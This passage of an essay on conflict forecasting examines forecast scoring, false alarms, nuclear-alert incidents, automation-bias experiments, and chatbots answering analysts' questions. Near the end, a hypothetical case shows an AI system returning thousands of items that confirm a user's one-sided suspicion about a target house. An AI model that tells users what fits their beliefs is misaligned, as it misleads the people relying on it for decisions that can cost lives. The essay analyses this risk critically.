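The observer is equally skilled in every row. After a surprise attack, an inquiry that counts only missed attacks may demand more warnings, and an agency can comply by lowering its threshold for an alarm. It will miss fewer attacks, but its analysts will be no better at telling a real threat from a harmless exercise. Comparing a machine with a human analyst by counting the wars each one warned of can mislead in the same way, because the machine may have raised more alarms.

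### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters who publish probabilities need a test that doesn't depend on anyone's threshold. One such test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives many countries a 10 percent risk, conflict should break out in about a tenth of them. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster who gave every country the base rate of 0.44 percent every month would be perfectly calibrated in the example. That forecast wouldn't help an analyst decide which countries to watch.

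Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen outbreak month has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet month. With a d′ of 2.5, that chance is about 96 percent, even though the system's alarms are usually wrong. For this reason, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, tuned part of their conflict model with a measure that gives no credit for correctly forecasting peace. It is based on the share of alarms that are right and the share of violent months caught.

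The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the risk is 7 percent can expect the best score by stating 7 percent rather than exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper."

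Rare events make the Brier score hard to interpret. In the example, a forecast of zero risk everywhere scores 0.00439. If the invented system instead gives the correct probabilities, 6.6 percent when its alarm sounds and 0.09 percent when it doesn't, it scores 0.00415. That is only about 5 percent better, although the system catches eight outbreaks in ten.

Forecasts of death tolls need a different score, because an average can hide the danger. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but only the first should worry a defence ministry. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole range of outcomes in the forecast:

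CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the number of people who actually died. The term 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero.

The score, which is lower for better forecasts, rewards confidence only when it is justified. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) works through a forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101. If nobody dies, F(x) is off by 0.1 for all values from 0 to 101, so the score is 0.1² × 101, or 1.01. If 101 people die, F(x) is off by 0.9 over the same range and the score is 81.81. A second forecast gives even chances of no deaths and 120 deaths, and scores 30 in both cases. If each outcome happens once, the second forecast does better, averaging 30 against 41.41. If nobody dies nine times out of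 ten, the first does better, averaging about 9 against 30.

### How the VIEWS challenge turned out

Hegre and colleagues used the CRPS as the main measure in a public contest. Thirteen teams entered 24 contributions, ranging from simple summaries of each country's past deaths to transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Using data up to April 2024, the teams forecast deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They submitted their forecasts in June 2024, before the outcomes could be known. In a preprint of the same title, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) compare this arrangement to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to a test before seeing the results.

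One year provides little evidence about rare events, so the teams also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data available before each year. The organisers compared them with simple benchmarks. Four of these covered whole countries:

| Benchmark | Forecast for each country | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No deaths in any month | 56.84 |
| Last value | Deaths continue at the latest monthly level | 158.16 |
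| World history | Random draws from all countries over 20 years | 56.17 |
| Conflictology | The country's last 12 monthly totals, each equally likely | 49.36 |

A forecast of zero deaths is hard to beat because 87 percent of country-months have none. The last-value benchmark did so badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679. Its data ended in October 2022, during some of the worst fighting in Ethiopia, and it probably projected that fighting through 2023, when a truce largely held.

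Like von der Maase's simple model, Conflictology uses only past deaths, but it led the rankings for both countries and map cells when PRIO reported interim results in February 2025. Two statistical models, one by Randahl and Vegelius and one by Brandt, were close behind for countries. Several months of the contest remained, so those rankings were not final.

For the map cells, Mittermaier and colleagues report that VIEWS later ranked their models first among all contributions. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so the ranking doesn't show that their models beat it. But in their results for 2018 to 2023, their main model beat the best benchmark on the CRPS every year, by 0.3 to 10 percent. They argue from simulated data that such small margins can reflect sizeable improvements when almost every cell is peaceful. The Brier example above, where a useful system gained only 5 percent,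 makes this plausible.

The teams at least had to state their uncertainty, which was an improvement on an earlier VIEWS competition. In that earlier competition, most models did worse than a forecast of no change in deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that a combination of all the models did significantly better than the average single model, so an agency with several mediocre forecasts may gain by combining them.

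A forecast can score well in these contests without being a good warning. Conflictology gives a country no chance of a new war after twelve peaceful months, yet it can lead a ranking because most scores come from places that stay peaceful or wars that continue. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their model's forecasts for 2018 gave less than a 1 percent chance of violence to a map cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where many people then died. Elsewhere, the model gave an elevated risk to cells that stayed quiet despite being near active fighting. It was better at finding dangerous places than at timing the violence.

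Their model's most likely death toll was above zero only in the cells with the most intense conflict. An official who asked for the most likely outcome would therefore be told "no deaths" for nearly everywhere. To get a warning, the official would have to choose a threshold far below 50 percent and accept the resulting false alarms.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

People who receive many false alarms respond less to later alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task to do while alarms sounded. A quarter, half or three quarters of the alarms were true, depending on the group. Most volunteers responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

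If analysts treated the invented system the same way, they would follow up about one alarm in 15, with no way to know which to pick. They would act on about one true alarm every two years. A system that detects 80 percent of outbreaks would then lead to action on about 5 percent of them.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested a decision closer to the choice between costs and losses described above. Participants decided whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Those who received many false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. A slightly lower false-alarm rate made little difference, but participants who were shown the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This favours giving officials the probability along with the alarm.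 However, the participants had little at stake and got feedback after each decision, while a warning analyst may wait months to learn whether an alarm was right. Experiments of this kind cannot show how quickly trust would fall in an intelligence agency.

Some of the drop in response is reasonable. The ministry with a threshold of 30 percent should ignore most of these alarms when deciding what to do with its battalion. But it would be a mistake to also stop taking steps that take little effort, such as reading the latest reports from the country.

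In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness, at considerable expense, after signs that Egypt might attack. The director of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and because no attack came that spring, his judgment carried more weight in the autumn, before war broke out. Egypt might never have intended to attack in the spring, but it might also have seen the Israeli preparations and waited.

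This ambiguity is known as the prevention paradox, in which a warning that leads to successful prevention looks false afterwards. Suppose governments act on the invented system's alarms and prevent four of the eight outbreaks it detected. Because those warnings worked, the record will show four true alarms and about 118 false ones, and the apparent success rate will fall from one in 15 to one in 30. A model later trained on this record will treat the same danger signs as less serious.

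The problem is smaller when officials use a warning to limit the damage, which Hegre and colleagues consider more realistic than preventing escalation. Stocking food in a district doesn't stop the war, so the war still appears in the data. When officials do try prevention, evaluators need to know which alarms they acted on, and governments rarely tell the VIEWS team. Even then, comparing those alarms with the ones officials ignored could mislead, because officials presumably act where the danger looks greatest.

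A forecaster can also abuse the paradox by claiming that every failed prediction prevented a war. The claim needs separate evidence, such as an order to attack that the adversary issued and then cancelled.

### Missile alarms and Petrov's judgment

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles face the base-rate problem with only minutes to decide. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made screens at other US command posts show varying numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines while officers confirmed that the sensors had detected no launch.

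Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack beginning in a given hour at 1 in 100,000, and the system then reports an attack. The system would report 95 percent of real attacks, and it produces a false report this serious in one hour out of 1,000. The report multiplies the odds by 950, but the chance of a real attack is still only about 1 in 100. If a separate radar that would detect 95 percent of attacks shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

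The second check helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. In 1979 several command posts saw the attack on their screens, but they all received the same faulty data, so their agreement was not additional evidence of an attack.

A 1 in 100 chance of a real attack may justify starting a bomber's engines, because this does little harm and the crew can switch them off again. Launching missiles at that probability would start a nuclear war by mistake in 99 cases out of 100. A launch therefore needs a much higher threshold than starting the engines, even when the alarm is the same.

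On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the centre that received data from his country's early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar found nothing in the following minutes. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

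Petrov also recalled thinking that the chances of a real attack were about even, an understandable estimate given how bad relations between the two countries were. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and the KGB's RYAN programme was looking for signs of such an attack. If an officer had put the chance of an attack in that hour at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the alarm in the example would have raised it to about 49 percent. The number of missiles could then have changed the estimate greatly. Suppose that one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. The odds would fall by a factor of 25, and the chance of a real attack would drop to about 4 percent.

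An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, and on every other night of the Cold War, but would have been useless in a real attack. Petrov doubted this particular alarm because of what he knew about American strategy and the satellites' record, which his screen did not show.

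## When analysts follow or reject machine advice

Petrov correctly rejected a machine's alarm. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to machine advice. They give volunteers a task and an aid that sometimes fails. The volunteers often follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice. Few of them were intelligence analysts, so the experiments are better evidence of what causes these errors than of how often they occur in a warning office.

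### An aid that was usually right

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Each student had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

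Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that had no prompt, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it 65 percent of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong prompts.

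The aid also raised the average number of correct responses. The report doesn't state the unaided students' score on the six wrong-prompt events, but it can be calculated from their other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
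| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about six where it failed, so they did better overall. This advantage would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about one event in five instead of one in eight and the students had responded the same way. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but the one event a warning system misses may be the start of a war, and good average performance would not make up for that.

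### Why people stop checking

People follow machine advice partly because a prompt that is usually right saves them the effort of looking for themselves. But some people look and still follow the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which someone follows a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from strong automation bias, in which someone knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Strong bias suggests that the person considers the machine more reliable than their own judgment. A rule requiring analysts to read the cables from a country's capital might help an analyst who never opened them, but it wouldn't help one who read them and still deferred to the forecast.

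It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an analyst checked a machine's advice or simply followed it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which professional pilots on a simulated flight received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In a study of airline cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A manager who wants to know whether analysts check a forecast should therefore look at which reports they opened, because analysts may sincerely misremember what they checked.

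Divided attention is another possible cause. The students in the simulator had to follow the target with a joystick while watching the gauges. Those with the aid followed the target no better than the other students and found the experiment just as difficult, so the aid doesn't seem to have freed their attention for the joystick. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias even among people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan, so a heavy workload can't be the only cause.

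Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload aren't automation bias. If a watch officer receives 400 alerts in a shift and has time to check 40, the resulting errors are the fault of whoever planned the shift. Their definition also requires that the person could have consulted contrary evidence. An analyst who accepts a forecast of calm for a country with no reporting may therefore be wrong without showing automation bias.

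People also put in less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75 percent as many uses for an object as they did alone. Working with a computer may have a similar effect. In the simulator, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). These students may have relied on the aid because they felt less responsible, or they may have explained their reliance that way afterwards.

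Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce these errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. An agency that asks a second analyst to approve every assessment might see the same result if each analyst relies on the other to check the machine. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that instructions meant to create this sense of accountability had no significant effect.

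A machine's good record can also make people check it less. Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this result as a paradox. Some of the reduction in checking is sensible, because a machine that errs once in 100 cases needs fewer checks than one that errs once in five, unless its errors do much more harm.

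A machine's good record can mislead a warning analyst. An analyst who stops checking the machine's output also stops finding its errors, so its record seems to improve. Most of the record also comes from quiet months, when even a system that never raised the alarm would be right. After three years of correct monthly forecasts of calm, an analyst has therefore learned very little about whether the system would detect an outbreak.

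People can follow a machine too often without thinking highly of it. The students in the simulator thought on average that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, yet they followed most of its wrong prompts. For similar reasons, Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, consider "over-reliance" a misleading term. People miss unannounced events for several reasons, and Alberdi et al. argue that training and new procedures address only some of them.

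### How far advice moves an estimate

When a judgment is a number, researchers can measure how much a person relied on advice. They use a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 10 percent, sees a forecast of 30 percent and settles on 16 percent. The weight the analyst gave the forecast is (16 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.3. It would be 0 if the analyst ignored the forecast and 1 if the analyst adopted it.

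According to Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, people usually give advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. If the adviser is another person chosen at random, they should generally give it 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates. The best weight depends on how good the adviser is. If the analyst's errors and the forecast's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

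w = V<sub>analyst</sub> / (V<sub>analyst</sub> + V<sub>forecast</sub>)

where V is the average squared error of each. Equal errors give a weight of 0.5. If the forecast's average squared error is a quarter of the analyst's, the best weight is 0.8. If it is four times the analyst's, the best weight is 0.2. An analyst who gives a weight of 0.45 would then be relying too little on the better forecast and too much on the worse one. The weight of advice measures reliance, and researchers need to know the quality of the advice before they can call that reliance a bias.

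Logg and colleagues controlled for quality by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after receiving the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the true weight. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. The result was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. The researchers also asked 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list for specialists in judgment, to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

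These academics probably had in mind well-known experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when the alternative was a human forecaster who did worse. They were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the algorithm's. But Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the same experiments who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than they chose a human, so people were reacting to visible errors and had no general dislike of algorithms.

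People also reject advice because they are confident in their own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. A test that offers only machine advice can't distinguish this confidence from distrust of machines, because someone who discounts all advice will also discount an algorithm's.

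### Professionals who discounted the algorithm

Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts regularly, the closest any of these experiments came to the work of warning analysts. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes one question from this research, which asked how likely a country was to face sanctions in response to cyber attacks. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg, calls the result paradoxical because the professionals had the most practice.

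The loss of accuracy shows that the professionals were wrong to give the advice so little weight. But they were presumably the smaller of the two samples, which had 301 and 70 people. The result also doesn't show that they distrusted algorithms in particular, since experienced forecasters may give little weight to anyone's advice.

Whether an analyst should follow an algorithm's advice also depends on the kind of algorithm. The advice on world events appears to have been the average estimate of many forecasters in a tournament, which is usually hard for one person to beat. But statistical conflict models are weakest at predicting outbreaks, so an analyst might be right to give little weight to such a model's forecast of a new war in a peaceful country.

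Experience doesn't always lead people to reject machine advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. The difference may lie in the work. A forecaster compares the machine's estimate with his own, whereas a pilot relies on the system to alert him to problems. A warning analyst does both, so he might dispute a forecast for the country he knows best and fail to notice that the system has missed something in a country he rarely thinks about.

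### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested reliance on AI in a military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from its wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

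After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

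Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more selective. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by asking where people had heard about AI, and experience by asking about programming and use of AI applications. They then used a statistical model to estimate how often people at each level would change their answer after receiving AI advice.

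| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape. Its right-hand end is less certain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The model's formula could produce only a simple bend, but the raw averages also rose and then fell, so the formula did not create the pattern.

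Two other results fit the idea that people rely on advice when they doubt themselves. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. People with more trust in AI changed their answers more often when they were told the AI was well tested, while information about testing had little effect on people with little trust in AI.

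Whether changing an answer is a mistake depends on how accurate the advice is. In this experiment, the advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when choosing between two answers. Participants couldn't know this because they received no feedback in the real rounds. Anyone who could identify the aircraft more accurately than that would have done better to ignore the advice. The most knowledgeable participants therefore look sensible partly because they changed their answers less. If the aid had been right 95 percent of the time, the same reluctance would have been algorithm aversion.

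Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence that knowledge improved people's choices. When participants who had done badly in practice changed their answers to follow the AI's advice, the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is better evidence of good judgment than the curve, because it accounts for whether the advice was correct.

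### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

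The researchers focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the recommendation against the picture. They defined automation bias as switching to a wrong recommendation and algorithm aversion as not following a correct one.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
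| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and this result is fairly solid. The two groups seemed about equally likely to reject correct advice, but that result has a serious problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing one error doesn't automatically reduce the other, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

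The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the trials counted, including those with correct advice. About half the trials had wrong advice, so the chance that wrong advice changed someone's answer was about twice as high, roughly 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. These higher figures are more useful for judging how dangerous a wrong recommendation is. Kahn and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, from a model that covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

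### What the aversion figure counts

The paper's test seems to include more than the cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, although the paper describes it as covering those cases. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice. If advice is right half the time, it will contradict about half of all first answers, regardless of how accurate participants are. About 262 of these trials should therefore have involved a contradiction, but the paper counts 516. For civilians, about 1,560 trials should have had AI advice and 780 should have involved a contradiction, but the paper counts 1,592.

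The counts therefore seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

The numbers support this reading. If half of the 516 trials (258) had correct advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" would be 89 percent of them, an extraordinary rate of rejection. During practice, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. If they did as well in these trials, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258, leaving about 59 in which they could have rejected correct advice. They switched to the advice in about 29 of those, so they would have rejected it only about 30 times, rather than 229.

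This estimate is rough. The same calculation for civilians, who got 52 percent right during practice, suggests that they accepted wrong advice more readily than correct advice, which is hard to believe. Practice scores may be a poor guide to the later rounds, and the split between right and wrong advice may not have been exactly even. The published totals therefore aren't enough to determine how often either group rejected good advice, whether the groups differed, or whether aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

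The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people switched, and the difference between them is unexplained. Its tables give 14 percent of trials for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Including the rounds without advice would lower the figures in the tables by only about a tenth, so it would not explain the gap. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets, so the comparison between the groups still holds.

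The paper also reports that cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. Cadets therefore seem to have paid attention to the evidence they had about the adviser's quality. Doing so could not have improved their scores, because the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

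### What might explain the cadets' result

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and experience with AI probably helped them, but say they can't prove it. Their model gives the AI explanation little support, since attending West Point predicted fewer errors but AI background did not. The result for AI background is also hard to reconcile with the earlier curve, although the model could detect only a steady rise or fall and would miss an effect that rose and then fell.

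Ability at the task may have contributed to the gap. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, close to what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

The groups also differed in ways the model leaves out. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. They are right about the identification itself, but three more years of using AI or reading about its mistakes could still have changed how people respond to its advice. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. A group of American students tested in 2025 would have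 been a better comparison.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, since the study did not test anyone before and after training. Michael Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." The article also calls the adviser a chatbot, although participants saw only a short recommendation and could not ask questions.

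The experiment did not measure omission errors, because cadets had to classify every aircraft and could not change their answer unless they received advice. It therefore can't show whether they would notice an attack that a warning system had missed. An aircraft classification was also much easier to check than a conflict forecast. Cadets could find the right answer within seconds by comparing the wings in the picture with a guide, whereas an analyst who receives a 12 percent forecast of civil war has no such guide and may never learn whether that probability was accurate.

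Surveys of attitudes also suggest that military users are cautious. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while agreement was more common among the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also cite research by Paul Lushenko, partly with Robert Sparrow, on trust in AI among US cadets and other members of the military. They report that some of those surveyed trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI." Such answers don't necessarily predict what people will do, since the pilots who wrote that a fire message was not enough to justify shutting down an engine had just shut one down because of such a message.

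### A simulated nuclear alert

For an undergraduate thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum (*AI-nuclear integration*), Tao put people in a position similar to Petrov's. The 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

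Some participants also received risk assessments that Tao had written but presented as the work of an AI trained on military data. The AI was reliable in the first four crises for one group, but for another it made an obvious mistake, reporting a high risk when the indicators showed a low one. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

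Among participants whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail. With 113 people in total, these percentages correspond to 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra people launching in the first group.

Participants generally launched when they put the chance of an enemy attack above about 61 percent. Someone who would have estimated 20 percent from the indicators alone would need to give the AI's estimate of 67 percent a weight of 0.87 to reach that threshold, since (61 − 20) / (67 − 20) = 0.87. The usual weight is only 0.30 to 0.35. If the people who launched started that low, they almost completely replaced their own estimate with the AI's after only four successful examples.

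Tao acknowledges several limits. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and the effect was tested in only one crisis. No group received the same warning from a human, so participants might have followed any adviser with a good record. In a real crisis, people might check more carefully because the stakes are high, or less carefully because of stress and years of experience with a reliable system.

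The group that had seen the AI fail behaved almost exactly like the group that had no AI. Tao treats exposure to an early failure as a successful way to prevent automation bias, and it worked in this crisis because the AI was wrong. But the group's behaviour resembles a fault that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described, in which people abandon a useful algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If the AI's warning in the fifth crisis had been correct, the same participants would have ignored it. The experiment included no such crisis, so it can't show whether an early failure taught people to judge the AI's advice or only to disregard it.

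## How chatbots can confirm what an analyst already believes

Participants in Tao's study read a risk estimate that did not depend on anything they had asked. A chatbot, by contrast, responds to a question in the analyst's own words, so a mistaken belief can shape the advice before the analyst decides how much to trust it.

### A question in place of a fixed target

Two officials who disagree about Chad see the same VIEWS forecast, but they may get different answers from a chatbot, because it has no fixed quantity to estimate and they may word their questions differently. In a typical system for analysts, a search program picks out stored documents that resemble the question. The language model then receives the question and the documents, and generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, based on what its training makes likely to come next. The wording of the question therefore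 affects both which documents are chosen and what the reply says.

Suppose one analyst asks a chatbot, "What signs are there that the northern army is preparing to attack?" Another asks what the northern army has done this month and how that compares with the same month in earlier years. The chatbot's search for the first question will favour reports that mention attacks and preparations. Its search for the second is more likely to find the annual exercise that explains the troop movements. The first answer could therefore leave out the exercise even if every sentence in it is accurate.

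The analyst also gets no error rate with the reply. An agency can test a chatbot on questions with known answers, but the result applies only to similar questions. An analyst may ask about a weapon or a militia that the testers never thought of, and the reply will be just as fluent. It may even use an official term such as "likely", but the word doesn't stand for a tested probability unless somebody has checked how often such replies are right.

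### Fifteen thousand items about one house

Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, has reportedly described how a one-sided question could lead to an attack on the wrong building. In his example, a member of the military becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may be linked to military activity. He asks an AI system for evidence that this is true instead of testing the idea. Within seconds, the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support it, but the house may still be entirely the wrong target.

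This account comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet that is hostile to the US military and credits the Fars news agency. The case is hypothetical, so the 15,000 items illustrate the danger and don't measure how often it occurs. But the reasoning holds regardless of who reports it. The system can confirm an analyst's belief without inventing anything, simply by following the request to find information that fits the belief and leave out the rest.

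An analyst can learn little from a large number of items until he knows how many the same request would return for an ordinary house. Suppose he repeats it for 100 houses he has no reason to suspect, and 40 of them return at least 15,000 items. Even if every house used by a militia would return that many, finding them for the suspected house would multiply the odds that a militia uses it by only 1/0.4, or 2.5. Odds of one in a thousand would rise to one in 400. The KGB officers with their list of lit windows also failed to make this kind of comparison.

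Young Journalists Club points out that many of the items could also come from a single source, from duplicated data or from a chain of inferences in which each depends on the last. Suppose the chance that the house is a military site starts at 1 in 100, and an informant says that it is one. He would say so 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, so his claim multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to about 4 percent. If other offices then copy his claim into their own reports, the probability should stay at about 4 percent, because the copies would exist whether he was right or wrong.

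An analyst who mistakes the copies for separate witnesses multiplies by four each time:

| Reports of the informant's claim | Correct probability | Probability if the analyst counts each report as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 91% |

Five reports are enough to turn a weak suspicion into near certainty, and a search program can easily find five that all repeat one claim. Analysts can avoid this by tracing each report to the person or sensor that first produced the information. According to Young Journalists Club, Moore wants users to be able to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before a final decision, and he wants the time that AI saves to go to human judgment.

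### Agreeing with the user

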